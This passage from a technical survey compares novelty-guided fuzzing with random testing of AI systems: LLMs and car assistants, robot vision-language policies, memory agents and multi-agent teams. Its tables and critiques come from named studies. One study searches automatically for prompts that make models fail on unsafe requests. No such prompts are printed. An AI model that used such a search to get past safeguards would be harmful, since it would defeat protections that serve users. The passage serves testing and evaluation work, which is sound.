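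Sorokin and colleagues provide the best comparison with random testing. Like a fuzzer, their search alters and recombines earlier tests, but it changes features such as politeness, restaurant type or spelling errors instead of randomly changing letters. A language model then writes the request. One version of the search is guided only by the quality of the response. Another also rewards prompts whose embeddings are far from those of earlier failures, and it replaces some unsuccessful tests with the most distant of several random candidates.

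The table compares the two versions with random testing. The failure figures are averages over the models tested in each setting, with two hours per run. To measure variety, the researchers grouped all methods' failures into clusters, took an equal number of failures from each method, and calculated the share of clusters that each method's sample covered.

| System tested | Failures: quality only / with novelty / random | Clusters reached: quality only / with novelty / random |
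|---|---|---|
| Models given unsafe requests | 207 / 120 / 77 | 50% / 58% / 65% |
| Navigation assistant, open-source | 136 / 91 / 50 | 75% / 86% / 82% |
| Navigation assistant, BMW | 196 / 147 / 125 | 94% / 99% / 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 90 / 50 / 25 | 47% / 50% / 54% |

Adding novelty to the search reduced the number of failures found by 25% to 45% in all four settings, but increased their variety. Random testing found the fewest failures, but they were as varied on average as those from the search with novelty. On a fifth system, a BMW prototype for car controls, guidance with novelty had almost no benefit, finding an average of 147 failures compared with 144 for random testing.

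Using samples of equal size makes the comparison of variety fair, but it slightly understates what a tester gains from the search, because the search's full list is longer than random testing's and may reach more clusters. Still, the novelty measure mostly offsets the narrowing caused by guiding the search toward failure. It compares only the wording of requests, so it counts two similarly worded requests as repeats even if they cause completely different mistakes.

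### Robot policies built on vision-language models

Some robot policies are language models that also process camera images and output movements. Their starting scenes consist largely of numbers, such as the positions of objects, so fuzzing transfers to them more directly. *VLATest* (2024) was an early fuzzer for these policies. Its tests took more than 580 hours of GPU time for 18,604 scenes, or nearly two minutes per scene, so a little extra computation to choose better scenes would add almost nothing to the total.

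*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novelty alone improves the choice of test scenes. The robot had to pick up one of seven objects. One method chose scenes at random. A second generated several candidates and ran the one furthest from all earlier scenes. Others combined this distance with a small model that learned from earlier results to predict failure. Each method ran 200 tests, repeated ten times for each policy. The table shows the share of tests that failed.

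| Policy | Random scenes | Most distant scenes | Best method with failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Choosing distant scenes raised the failure rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. With 2,000 tests per method, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Predicting failure raised the failure rate by 18 to 29 points for the three policies that did not already fail almost every time.

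The failures also covered slightly more areas of the table with prediction, but that is expected of a method that finds nearly twice as many failures. The predictor is told which object is in the scene, so it may partly have learned to keep choosing the objects that are hardest to grasp. Nearly all objects had at least one failure, but that does not show how evenly the failures were spread across objects.

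Diversity helped more with retraining. Zhao and colleagues retrained three policies on the policies' own successful runs in difficult environments found by Q-DEG, a quality-diversity search that uses the policy's internal activations. They did the same with environments from random variation around the normal scene and from a search that only maximized failures. They then tested every policy on the normal tasks and on held-out environments from all three methods.

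| Policy | Average success before retraining | After random variation | After failure-only search | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% |

Q-DEG gave the best average for all three policies, although for π0.5 its lead over the failure-only search was less than two points. Success on the normal tasks fell by 2 to 7 points. These results are better evidence that varied training data helps than the BipedalWalker experiments, partly because successful runs show the policy what to do.

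Zhao and colleagues also tried sampling every setting uniformly from its full permitted range. For π0-FAST, this produced no environments in which the policy sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded, because the scenes were so strange that it always failed. The result of a comparison with random testing therefore depends heavily on the range the random tests are drawn from. For a coding agent, random repositories and instructions would be an even worse baseline than random scenes, and ordinary tasks with random alterations would be a fairer one.

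### Agents with memory and teams of agents

Agents that store information between conversations can fail even when everything in memory is correct. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a fuzzer called U-Fuzz. For example, U-Fuzz might reword "Where does Emma live?" or record that Emma has moved, then check whether the agent uses the right memory.

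U-Fuzz keeps a mutated test if the test retrieves a memory entry that no earlier test in that round retrieved, or retrieves known entries in a new combination or order. It does not use failures to decide which tests to keep. The table shows the average number of unique failures in 8,000 executions for four memory systems, tested on conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark.

| Memory system | Random mutation | Unguided language model | New entries only | U-Fuzz |
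|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 27.3 | 30.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 |

U-Fuzz found about three to four times as many failures as random mutation with the same number of executions, so speed cannot explain the difference. This is the most favorable result for novelty guidance among language-model systems. In Graphiti, U-Fuzz found twice as many failures as the method guided only by new memory entries, although they reached similar shares of the memory (46% and 47%), so reaching new entries was not enough on its own.

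It is less clear how much of this comes from novelty, because U-Fuzz also systematically tries every type of change that applies to each seed and prioritizes rewordings that greatly alter what the agent retrieves. Its novelty test is also easy to pass. If a memory has 100 entries and the agent retrieves five, there are about nine billion possible ordered lists, so almost any new question could produce a new one. As with MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, testing a version that keeps mutants at random would settle the question.

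Meng and colleagues also ran U-Fuzz without access to the retrieved entries, keeping tests that produced unfamiliar responses instead. It still found more failures than random mutation and the unguided language model. This version could work with commercial agents whose internals the tester can't see. Both versions, though, measure novelty over the answer to one request, which is much shorter than a coding agent's run.

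*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty over whole runs. The fuzzer tests teams of agents, such as a script writer, voice actor, graphic designer and director that together produce a short video. A language model reads the program's code and lists what each agent might do and the orders in which the agents might act. After each run, a model matches the log to these lists. If the run covered something new, the fuzzer becomes more likely to reuse that seed and type of mutation.

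FLARE covered 96.9% of the possible orders in 16 applications, compared with 87.4% for the best baseline, and found 61 failures, five of which were crashes. The three baseline fuzzers could detect only crashes and found between two and six each, while FLARE also used language models to look for mistakes in the logs. FLARE's larger total may come entirely from this better oracle, since one baseline found more crashes than FLARE did.

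Some of the failures could probably be found without a search. In the video application, a setting prevents any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the director can't end the job after making the video and gets stuck in a loop. An ordinary run would likely reveal this. FLARE's mutations also include replacing an agent's language model with a different one, so a failure after that change occurs in a different system from the one the developer built.

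A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no study that measures novelty over whole language-model agent episodes and compares it with random testing under the same oracle. FLARE has most of what such a study needs. Its developers could rerun it with randomly chosen seeds and mutations, give the logs to the same judges, and repeat each failing run to measure how often it fails.
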